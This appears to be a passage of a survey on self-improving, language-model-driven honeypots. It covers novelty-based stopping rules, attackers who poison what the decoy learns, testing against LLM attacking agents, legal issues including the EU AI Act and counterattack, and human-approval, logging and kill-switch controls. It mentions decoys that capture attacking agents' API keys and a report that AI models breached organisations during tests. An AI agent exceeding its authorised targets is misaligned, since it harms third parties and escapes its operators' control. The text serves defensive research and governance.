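N is the number of observations so far, and n₁ is the number of techniques seen exactly once. Suppose a decoy has produced 10,000 labelled observations, and 12 techniques appear only once. The chance that the next observation shows a new technique is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

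This can serve as a stopping rule. At that rate, the decoy needs about 833 observations to find one new technique. If each observation costs two cents in model calls and analysis, the next discovery costs about $17. If that is too expensive, the owner can stop the decoy or, in a self-improving system, let the program try another configuration.

The rule depends on what counts as an observation. If 9,000 of the 10,000 came from one repetitive bot that a simple filter could remove, the estimate for the remaining traffic would be ten times higher, at 12 in 1,000 (1.2%), which might justify continuing.

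The estimate also assumes that future attacks will come from the same mixture as past ones. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public on 10 December 2021, and Möller reports that related scanning then increased noticeably. A decoy that on 9 December seemed unlikely to yield anything new could have been valuable the next day. A stopping rule should therefore reduce expensive interaction but leave a simple sensor running.

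### False novelty

The estimate depends on the number of techniques seen only once, which labelling mistakes can easily inflate. Suppose the classifier in the example mislabels 1% of the 10,000 observations, or 100. If 20 of these each receive a label that appears nowhere else, the number of techniques seen once rises from 12 to 32, and the estimated chance of something new rises from 0.12% to 0.32%, although the attackers have done nothing new. The owner then keeps paying for a decoy that has stopped producing discoveries.

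An error rate of 1% is optimistic, since LogPrécis mislabelled almost 9% of tokens with only seven possible labels. Using a small set of labels avoids some false discoveries, but it can also hide real ones, because the classifier assigns familiar labels even to unfamiliar behaviour.

Optimisation makes this worse, because a configuration that attracts commands that confuse the classifier will appear to produce more information, and the program will choose it more often. Measuring novelty in the raw text would not help, because a script with a random password looks new every time. A better safeguard is to have a person confirm each apparent discovery before the program is rewarded for it. In the example, that means checking 32 observations instead of 10,000.

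### Attackers who teach the system

Anyone who can reach a honeypot can influence what it learns. Huang and Zhu name the risk that attackers who recognise the decoys will behave misleadingly, and leave learning under those conditions to future work. For example, an attacker preparing a campaign against mail servers could send strange but harmless commands to a decoy's database. If the system rewards novelty, it may rebuild itself as a database server and miss the real campaign.

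Longer sessions can also distort the results. Suppose 1,000 ordinary sessions average three commands each, and an attacker adds 50 sessions of 100 commands. The average rises to 7.6. The median, or middle value, would barely change, but it would also ignore a rare session in which a skilled intruder typed 100 useful commands, which is what the owner hopes to record. Limiting the influence of each address helps only partly, because attackers can use many addresses. Unusual sessions need a check before they affect the configuration, even if that slows the loop.

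Attackers who leave can also distort the data. A decoy collects little data on visitors who leave when they become suspicious, as the agents designed by Xie and colleagues do, and much more on those who stay. It can therefore get better at keeping the attackers it already fools while remaining obvious to the rest.

### Testing a moving target

Attacking agents and honeypots could also improve against each other in the closed environment that Bridges and colleagues propose for generating labelled sessions. But a decoy trained against one model may learn that model's habits, such as which file names it opens first. Other attackers can behave very differently, since all the API keys AgentTrap captured came from two of eight tools.

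The final test therefore needs attackers that were not used in training, preferably with a different model and a different harness. Researchers can use one group of agents to train the decoy, another to choose between versions, and a third only for the final measurement. If they change the decoy after seeing that result, they need new attackers for the next test. They should also rerun the control tasks in *Honeyval*, with real applications and harmless requests, after every change, because a decoy can become more engaging while becoming a worse imitation.

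Attackers change too. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing old and new versions of both sides. In this invented example, each figure is the share of an agent's actions that it spends on the decoy:

| | Last year's attackers | This year's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original decoy | 60% | 30% |
| Changed decoy | 55% | 50% |

The changes made the decoy considerably more effective against new attackers and slightly less effective against old ones. Comparing only last year's result (60%) with this year's (50%) would suggest that they had made it worse. To repeat this test, researchers need to keep the old attackers. They can do this with open-weight models and saved harnesses, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model at any time.

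On the internet, where the owner can't choose the attackers, the equivalent is a frozen baseline, an unchanged copy of the original decoy that runs at the same time and receives a random share of the visitors. Suppose the learning version records four new techniques in October and ten in November, while the frozen copy goes from four to eight. Most of the learning version's increase then came from a change in the traffic. A third copy that changes at random would help separate the effect of learning from the effect of change alone. Attackers may learn to recognise the frozen copy, so almost any change could help a decoy escape recognition, even if the system had learned nothing.

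The baseline also shows whether the extra components are worth adding. In the experiments by Roh and colleagues, the static plan protected applications about as well as the version with a live responder. A self-improving honeypot would need to beat a good fixed design by enough to justify the labelling, testing and supervision it requires.

Some changes will make the decoy worse, so the owner needs a way to undo them, called rollback. This requires a saved copy of the settings, prompts, model weights and classifier for every version. The owner should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as failed control tasks or a doubling of the cost per confirmed discovery. A returning attacker may notice if files disappear, so it is safer to apply the restored version only to new visitors. The owner must also remove any misleading sessions from the training data, or the next update may bring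 the same fault back.

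## Law, responsibility and control over automated deception

A honeypot that rebuilds itself may start to collect different data or attract different visitors, and either change can alter its owner's legal duties. Most of those duties predate language models. *Security Monitoring of the Cyber Space* (2016) lists three concerns for owners in the United States: laws that limit monitoring, the risk that attackers will use the system to harm others, and attackers' claims that it entrapped them. Owners in the EU and the UK have the same concerns but different rules. How the rules apply to a particular decoy depends on how it works.

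### Recording visitors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can treat a visitor's network address as personal data even if the person behind it is committing a crime, so a honeypot's owner needs a lawful ground for keeping it. The usual ground is "legitimate interests", which the owner must weigh against the rights of the person recorded. The regulation's introductory text gives network security as an example of such an interest, and the UK's version of the GDPR has the same ground. According to *Honeypot Implementation in a Cloud Environment* (2023), Sokol and colleagues concluded that this ground covers honeypot owners.

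An owner may keep no more data than the purpose requires, but there is no fixed limit on how long they may keep it. For example, an owner who studies attack methods could delete the addresses after a few weeks and keep the commands.

Recording the content of a session can also count as interception. The US Wiretap Act generally prohibits interception but allows it by a participant in the communication or by someone who has a participant's consent. A company can argue that it is a participant when its own decoy answers the visitor. That argument is weaker if two intruders use the decoy to talk to each other. In 2001 the Patriot Act added an exception for monitoring computer trespassers, but it covers only people acting with government authority.

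In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes unlawful interception an offence but exempts whoever controls a private system. Regulations from 2018 also allow businesses to monitor for unauthorised use if they make reasonable efforts to inform users. A login banner saying that the owner monitors the system helps in both countries, and it doesn't reveal the decoy if the company's real servers show the same banner.

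### Entrapment

*A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) defines entrapment as persuading somebody to commit a crime they had no previous intention of committing. It adds that a honeypot arguably doesn't do this, because it waits for visitors and doesn't persuade anyone.

Entrapment is also mainly a limit on the state. In the US, it is a defence, and the defendant must show that the government induced the crime. British courts can stop a prosecution if the police caused the offence, and the European Court of Human Rights has found a trial unfair for the same reason. *Demystifying Deception Technology* (Fraunholz, Duque Anton and colleagues, 2018) cites two legal studies that concluded that only law enforcement officers can entrap anyone. Entrapment is therefore unlikely to be a problem for a private owner unless the police asked for the decoy or helped to run it.

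The argument that a honeypot only waits is weaker when a language model runs it. AgentTrap, the decoy that tries to obtain an attacker's API key, gives stronger hints as the visitor continues, and the chatbot defence by Wu and colleagues asks questions designed to bring out bad intentions. If the police ran such a system and the model was the first to suggest a crime, the defendant would have a much better case than someone who broke into an unattended server.

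Private owners also face an ethical objection. *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (2018) points out that many malicious users are not adults and that an owner cannot tell a visitor's age. A decoy designed to hold attention for as long as possible may therefore keep a child engaged.

### If attackers use the decoy against others

An owner who connects a deliberately weak machine to the internet puts other people at risk, because intruders can use it to attack them. *Ermittlung von Verwundbarkeiten mit elektronischen Koedern*, a German paper on networks of honeypots, describes the argument that this lowers the security of the whole internet and that the owner has a special responsibility towards anyone attacked from the honeypot.

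*Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020) attributes a similar duty to EU law. It quotes a rule that somebody who "creates or controls a dangerous situation" may have to protect others from damage. The wording matches the Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding text drafted by legal scholars. Whether an owner must pay compensation depends mostly on national law. In the US and the UK, a victim would normally have to show that the owner owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage.

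Controls on outgoing traffic are useful legally as well as technically because they are evidence of reasonable care. But they don't cover everything a decoy with a capable model can do. An intruder could ask the model to write attack code and then run the code from another machine, without the decoy opening an outgoing connection.

### InferD's ethical argument

InferD, which imitates AI services, avoids that risk by running no model. Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that this design makes the decoy ethical. They apply three conditions from earlier work. The owner must not attack third parties, entrap people who would not otherwise have acted, or let the honeypot relay attacks. InferD sends prepared replies and blocks outgoing traffic, so meeting these conditions does not depend on the owner's good behaviour.

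They also argue that the research needs no consent from the people it records, doesn't interfere with anyone else's systems, and collects data that researchers couldn't get any other way. They consider the deception proportionate because it affects only people who are already running automated scans or trying to gain unauthorised access.

This is a good argument about harm to third parties, but it is less complete on privacy. The design forbids disclosing visitors' real addresses, but the paper doesn't discuss the legal basis for collecting them or how long to keep them. A substantial share of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, many of which map the internet for research or security. A fake server wastes little of these services' time, but it can put false entries in their data.

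The proportionality condition also has less support than it appears to. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite the survey by Fraunholz and colleagues for it, but the survey's discussion of ethics contains no such condition. That discussion mostly lists open questions, including whether researchers may include people in an experiment without their knowledge.

The argument also applies only to the passive decoy they tested. They propose planting fake keys where thieves collect stolen ones, which would no longer be passive. That could still be ethical, but the decoy's owner would have to consider who else might find and try a key, such as a researcher checking whether a leak is real.

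### Sending the session to a model provider

Under the GDPR, the owner of a decoy that uses a hosted model normally needs a contract that controls how the provider uses the attacker's data. The owner may also need other safeguards if the data leaves Europe.

Some of this data belongs to people who never visited the decoy. An intruder may paste in a list of stolen passwords or use the decoy to store a victim's files. The model doesn't need the visitor's network address to imitate a shell, so the owner can leave it out of the prompt. Ordinary code can also replace recognisable card numbers and email addresses before the prompt reaches the model, although the reply may then be less convincing.

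A honeypot's owner can lose their account with the model provider for breaking its usage rules, even if they break no law. Providers commonly forbid help with malicious hacking. A honeypot sends the model real attack commands all day, and an automated check may wrongly classify the account holder, who is the target, as the attacker. Written permission from the provider is the safest arrangement.

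OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to present its models' output as human-written. A decoy that imitates an employee in a chat window probably breaks such a rule, but one that imitates a Linux shell doesn't obviously break it, because nobody expects a person to write a folder listing.

### Does the EU AI Act require a decoy to identify itself?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Telling attackers this would defeat the purpose of most honeypot shells that use a language model to write their responses.

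The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets four conditions that must all hold for the transparency duty to apply: the system must be an AI system, and its exchange must be genuinely two-way, direct, and with people. Communication between machines is therefore not covered. The Commission doesn't mention honeypots on that page, but the conditions make it reasonably clear whether the duty applies to some of them.

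| Decoy | Likely position under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|
| Fixed replies and simple rules, as in InferD or Ollure | Outside, because it is not an AI system |
| A model-written decoy in a closed test with attacking agents | Outside, because no people take part |
| A model-written shell open to the internet | Unclear, because both programs and people visit |
| A chatbot that misleads suspicious users | Inside, but the duty is only to disclose that it is AI |

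The last row is less of a problem for the owner than it seems. The paragraph requires a notice that the user is talking to an AI system, which an ordinary chatbot usually carries already. It does not require disclosing that the system is a trap.

For the public shell, much depends on the word "intended". An owner could argue that the decoy is meant for LLM agents and that people reach it only by accident. This argument is risky because the Commission's final guidelines require agents to disclose what they are when they are reasonably likely to interact with a human, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. An owner whose log shows human visitors would find it hard to argue that such interaction was unlikely.

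The AI Act's transparency rules exempt AI systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences", with safeguards for other people's rights. Orrick reports that "law" here means EU or national law, and gives an undercover AI agent as an example. A police decoy with a proper legal basis should qualify. A company that wants to detect crime has a weaker claim, because its general right to protect its network may not count as authorisation. A forum post, *Concerning Law Enforcement Exemptions in Draft AI Act Transparency Guidelines*, objected that the exemption in the draft guidelines would extend to security companies. Even on that reading, a company would need a law authorising the use.

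Researchers have a better exception, because the Act excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), from May, gives the example of a study on whether people can tell an AI system from a human. The experiment with 89 students on a real or simulated Ubuntu machine looks very similar. The exclusion ends if the system is also used outside research, so a university could not rely on it for a decoy that also protects its own network. Publishing the decoy as open-source software doesn't remove the duty either.

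The duty in the first paragraph falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A company that builds its own decoy is a provider, but if it buys one, the vendor is the provider. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, and the owner of a public decoy can't easily know where its visitors are. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

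One possible solution is to put the same AI notice on the company's real servers and its decoys, so that the notice doesn't reveal which are decoys. But the draft guidelines rule out unclear or ambiguous signals, so a vague line that "this system may use AI" might not be enough.

The second paragraph of Article 50 could also expose a decoy, because it requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Orrick explains that under the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act, signatories must put an invisible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Most shell replies are shorter, but a fake report or a long settings file may be longer. An attacker who could read the watermark would know that a model had written the file. For now, the code allows providers to limit text detection to verified experts. Systems on the market before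 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

### Counterattack

"Active defence" covers methods that differ greatly in legal status. An owner may generally fill their own server with fake files, slow a visitor down, block an account or store text that makes a model refuse to continue. Different legal rules apply when the decoy's code runs on somebody else's machine, as it does with Mantis's active mode, BlackSea and ArtexPot.

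The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. It exempts lawful police and intelligence work but has no exemption for victims. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers anyone who causes a computer to perform a function to gain access they know is unauthorised. This wording fits a file that gives the defender control when someone opens it. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of illegal access.

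The attacker's choice to steal the file and run it is a poor defence for the defender, because a person who runs a password tool does not thereby agree to give its supplier control of the machine. Ordinary malware also depends on victims opening files. AgentTrap is a harder case, since the agent sends its API key to the defender. Receiving the key on one's own server is probably less serious than using it to enter an account without permission. The defender can report the key to the model provider instead.

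Supporters of active defence argue that the existing rules favour criminals. The police are slow and often have no power in the attacker's country, while an agent can do serious damage in minutes. Code on the attacker's machine might identify the operator or stop the attack before the data is gone. In 2017 and 2019, members of the US Congress proposed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given some protection to victims who left their own network to identify or disrupt an intruder. The bill required them to notify the FBI first and did not allow them to destroy other people's data. Neither version passed.

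In 2015, the US Congress authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, but not measures that give unauthorised access to other people's systems or substantially harm those systems. In guidance revised in 2018, the Justice Department tells victims of cyberattacks not to enter or damage another network, even one that appears to be involved in the attack.

The strongest reason for that advice is that the attacking machine often belongs to another victim. Attackers route their traffic through hijacked servers, and LLMjackers also use somebody else's model. Automation turns a small error rate into a likely accident. If each counterattack has a 2% chance of reaching an innocent person's machine, and the cases are independent, 50 counterattacks have a 64% chance of reaching at least one:

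1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The operator of an attacking agent may not be a criminal. Companies hire authorised testers who use the same attack tools as criminals, and a mistyped address can send a test to the wrong organisation. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. If one of those organisations had used a decoy that strikes back, the decoy's code might have run inside Anthropic's systems. The organisation would have had a real grievance, but calling Anthropic would have stopped the agent with much less danger.

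A private owner therefore has few lawful ways to counterattack in any of the three jurisdictions. The practical alternative is to isolate the visitor, save the evidence, and contact the hosting company, the model provider and the police. Researchers who test a counterattack in a laboratory don't face the same problem if they own both machines.

### Who may change the decoy

None of these laws specifies which changes to a self-changing honeypot need human approval. The suggested division below is based on how far a mistake could spread.

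| Change | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Names, banners and fake files within a tested template | The program | The change affects only the decoy and is easy to undo |
| A new service, a new place for bait or a new kind of recorded data | The owner | It attracts different visitors and may need a new privacy assessment |
| Model-written replies in place of fixed ones, or a new model provider | The owner, after legal advice | Article 50 may start to apply, or attackers' data may go to another company |
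| A new blocking rule on real machines | The security team | It could lock out a customer |
| Outgoing traffic, the spending limit, the log or the stop control | A person, using an account the program cannot reach | These controls limit the damage from every other mistake |
| Code that runs on a visitor's machine | Nobody without legal authority | It is probably unauthorised access |

Approval is only useful if the reviewer has time to think. Somebody who receives fifty proposed changes a day will soon accept them without reading them. The program should group small changes, show what each proposal would change and identify the recordings that led to it. Those recordings may contain text that an attacker wrote to influence the system, so the reviewer needs to see them as well as a model's summary.

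For every change, the log should record the old and new versions, the time, the sessions that prompted it, the test results and the person or rule that approved it. Each later session should carry the version number so that the owner can tell which version of the decoy a visitor saw. The decoy should be able to add log entries but not edit or delete them, so that an intruder who takes it over can't alter earlier entries.

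The people on duty must be able to stop the decoy without asking its developer. The control should cut its network connection from outside, because a compromised machine might ignore an instruction to shut down. Some events justify an automatic stop:

- an unexpected outgoing connection
- a failure of the log
- a change that nobody approved
- signs that an innocent person has connected, such as a genuine coding session sent to a fake model.

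A sudden stop may reveal the decoy, but that is less serious than letting it harm somebody. The owner should save a copy of the decoy for investigation, and only a person should be able to restart it. Rehearsing the stop is also worthwhile, since a control that nobody has tried may not work.

Responsibility for the remaining mistakes is less settled. According to Fraunholz and colleagues, Rowe and Rrushi place ethical responsibility for deceptive software on its programmer, and consider self-modifying code and artificial intelligence part of the problem. Holding the programmer responsible works well when one team writes and runs the decoy. But the developer of an open-source honeypot cannot foresee every configuration, and anyone who lets it change itself has chosen to accept some of that uncertainty. It seems fairer to hold the developer responsible for safe default settings and honest documentation,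 and the owner for the limits they set and the warnings they ignore.

### Publishing methods that attackers also read

Hammouchi and Lenzini have published InferD's code, and Elzer and colleagues have published Ollure's code and a dataset of its traffic. Other researchers can check and build on this work, but attackers can also study it for fingerprints that reveal the decoys. Publication weakens deception more than it weakens most security methods, because a decoy is "significantly more effective if the presence is unknown", as Fraunholz and colleagues put it, whereas encryption is supposed to stay safe even when everybody knows how it works.

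Keeping the program secret is still a weak solution. Attackers can probe a decoy without its source code, and owners who can't examine the program will find it harder to discover its faults. A better compromise is to publish the general method and keep private the details of each deployment, such as its fake names, planted keys, stored replies and exact delays. InferD's published material includes the format of its reply pools, so an owner can fill the same structure with different text. This protects only owners who change the defaults, as the thousands of honeypots with default settings showed.

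Published honeypot fingerprints can even help defenders. Rowe and colleagues proposed making real machines look like honeypots, so that attackers who fear exposure leave them alone. A company could copy a few well-known signs of the Cowrie honeypot onto a genuine server. This would work only on attackers who avoid honeypots, but the agents in the Rouxii experiment usually attacked the ones they had recognised.

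Sharing recorded data needs more caution than sharing software. Elzer and colleagues describe their dataset as pseudo-anonymised, but replacing an address with a code may not make the data anonymous under the GDPR if somebody can still connect it to a person. The recorded commands can also contain names, passwords and stolen files. Researchers can publish totals and selected examples, and give the full sessions only to people who agree to protect them.

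Counterattack methods are the hardest to publish responsibly. A paper on a flaw in an attack tool lets defenders judge its claims, but it also helps the tool's developers fix the flaw and shows criminals how to attack lawful testers who use similar software. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for unauthorised access. Researchers can reduce these risks by reporting the success rate and the type of weakness but leaving out the files that carry out the counterattack.
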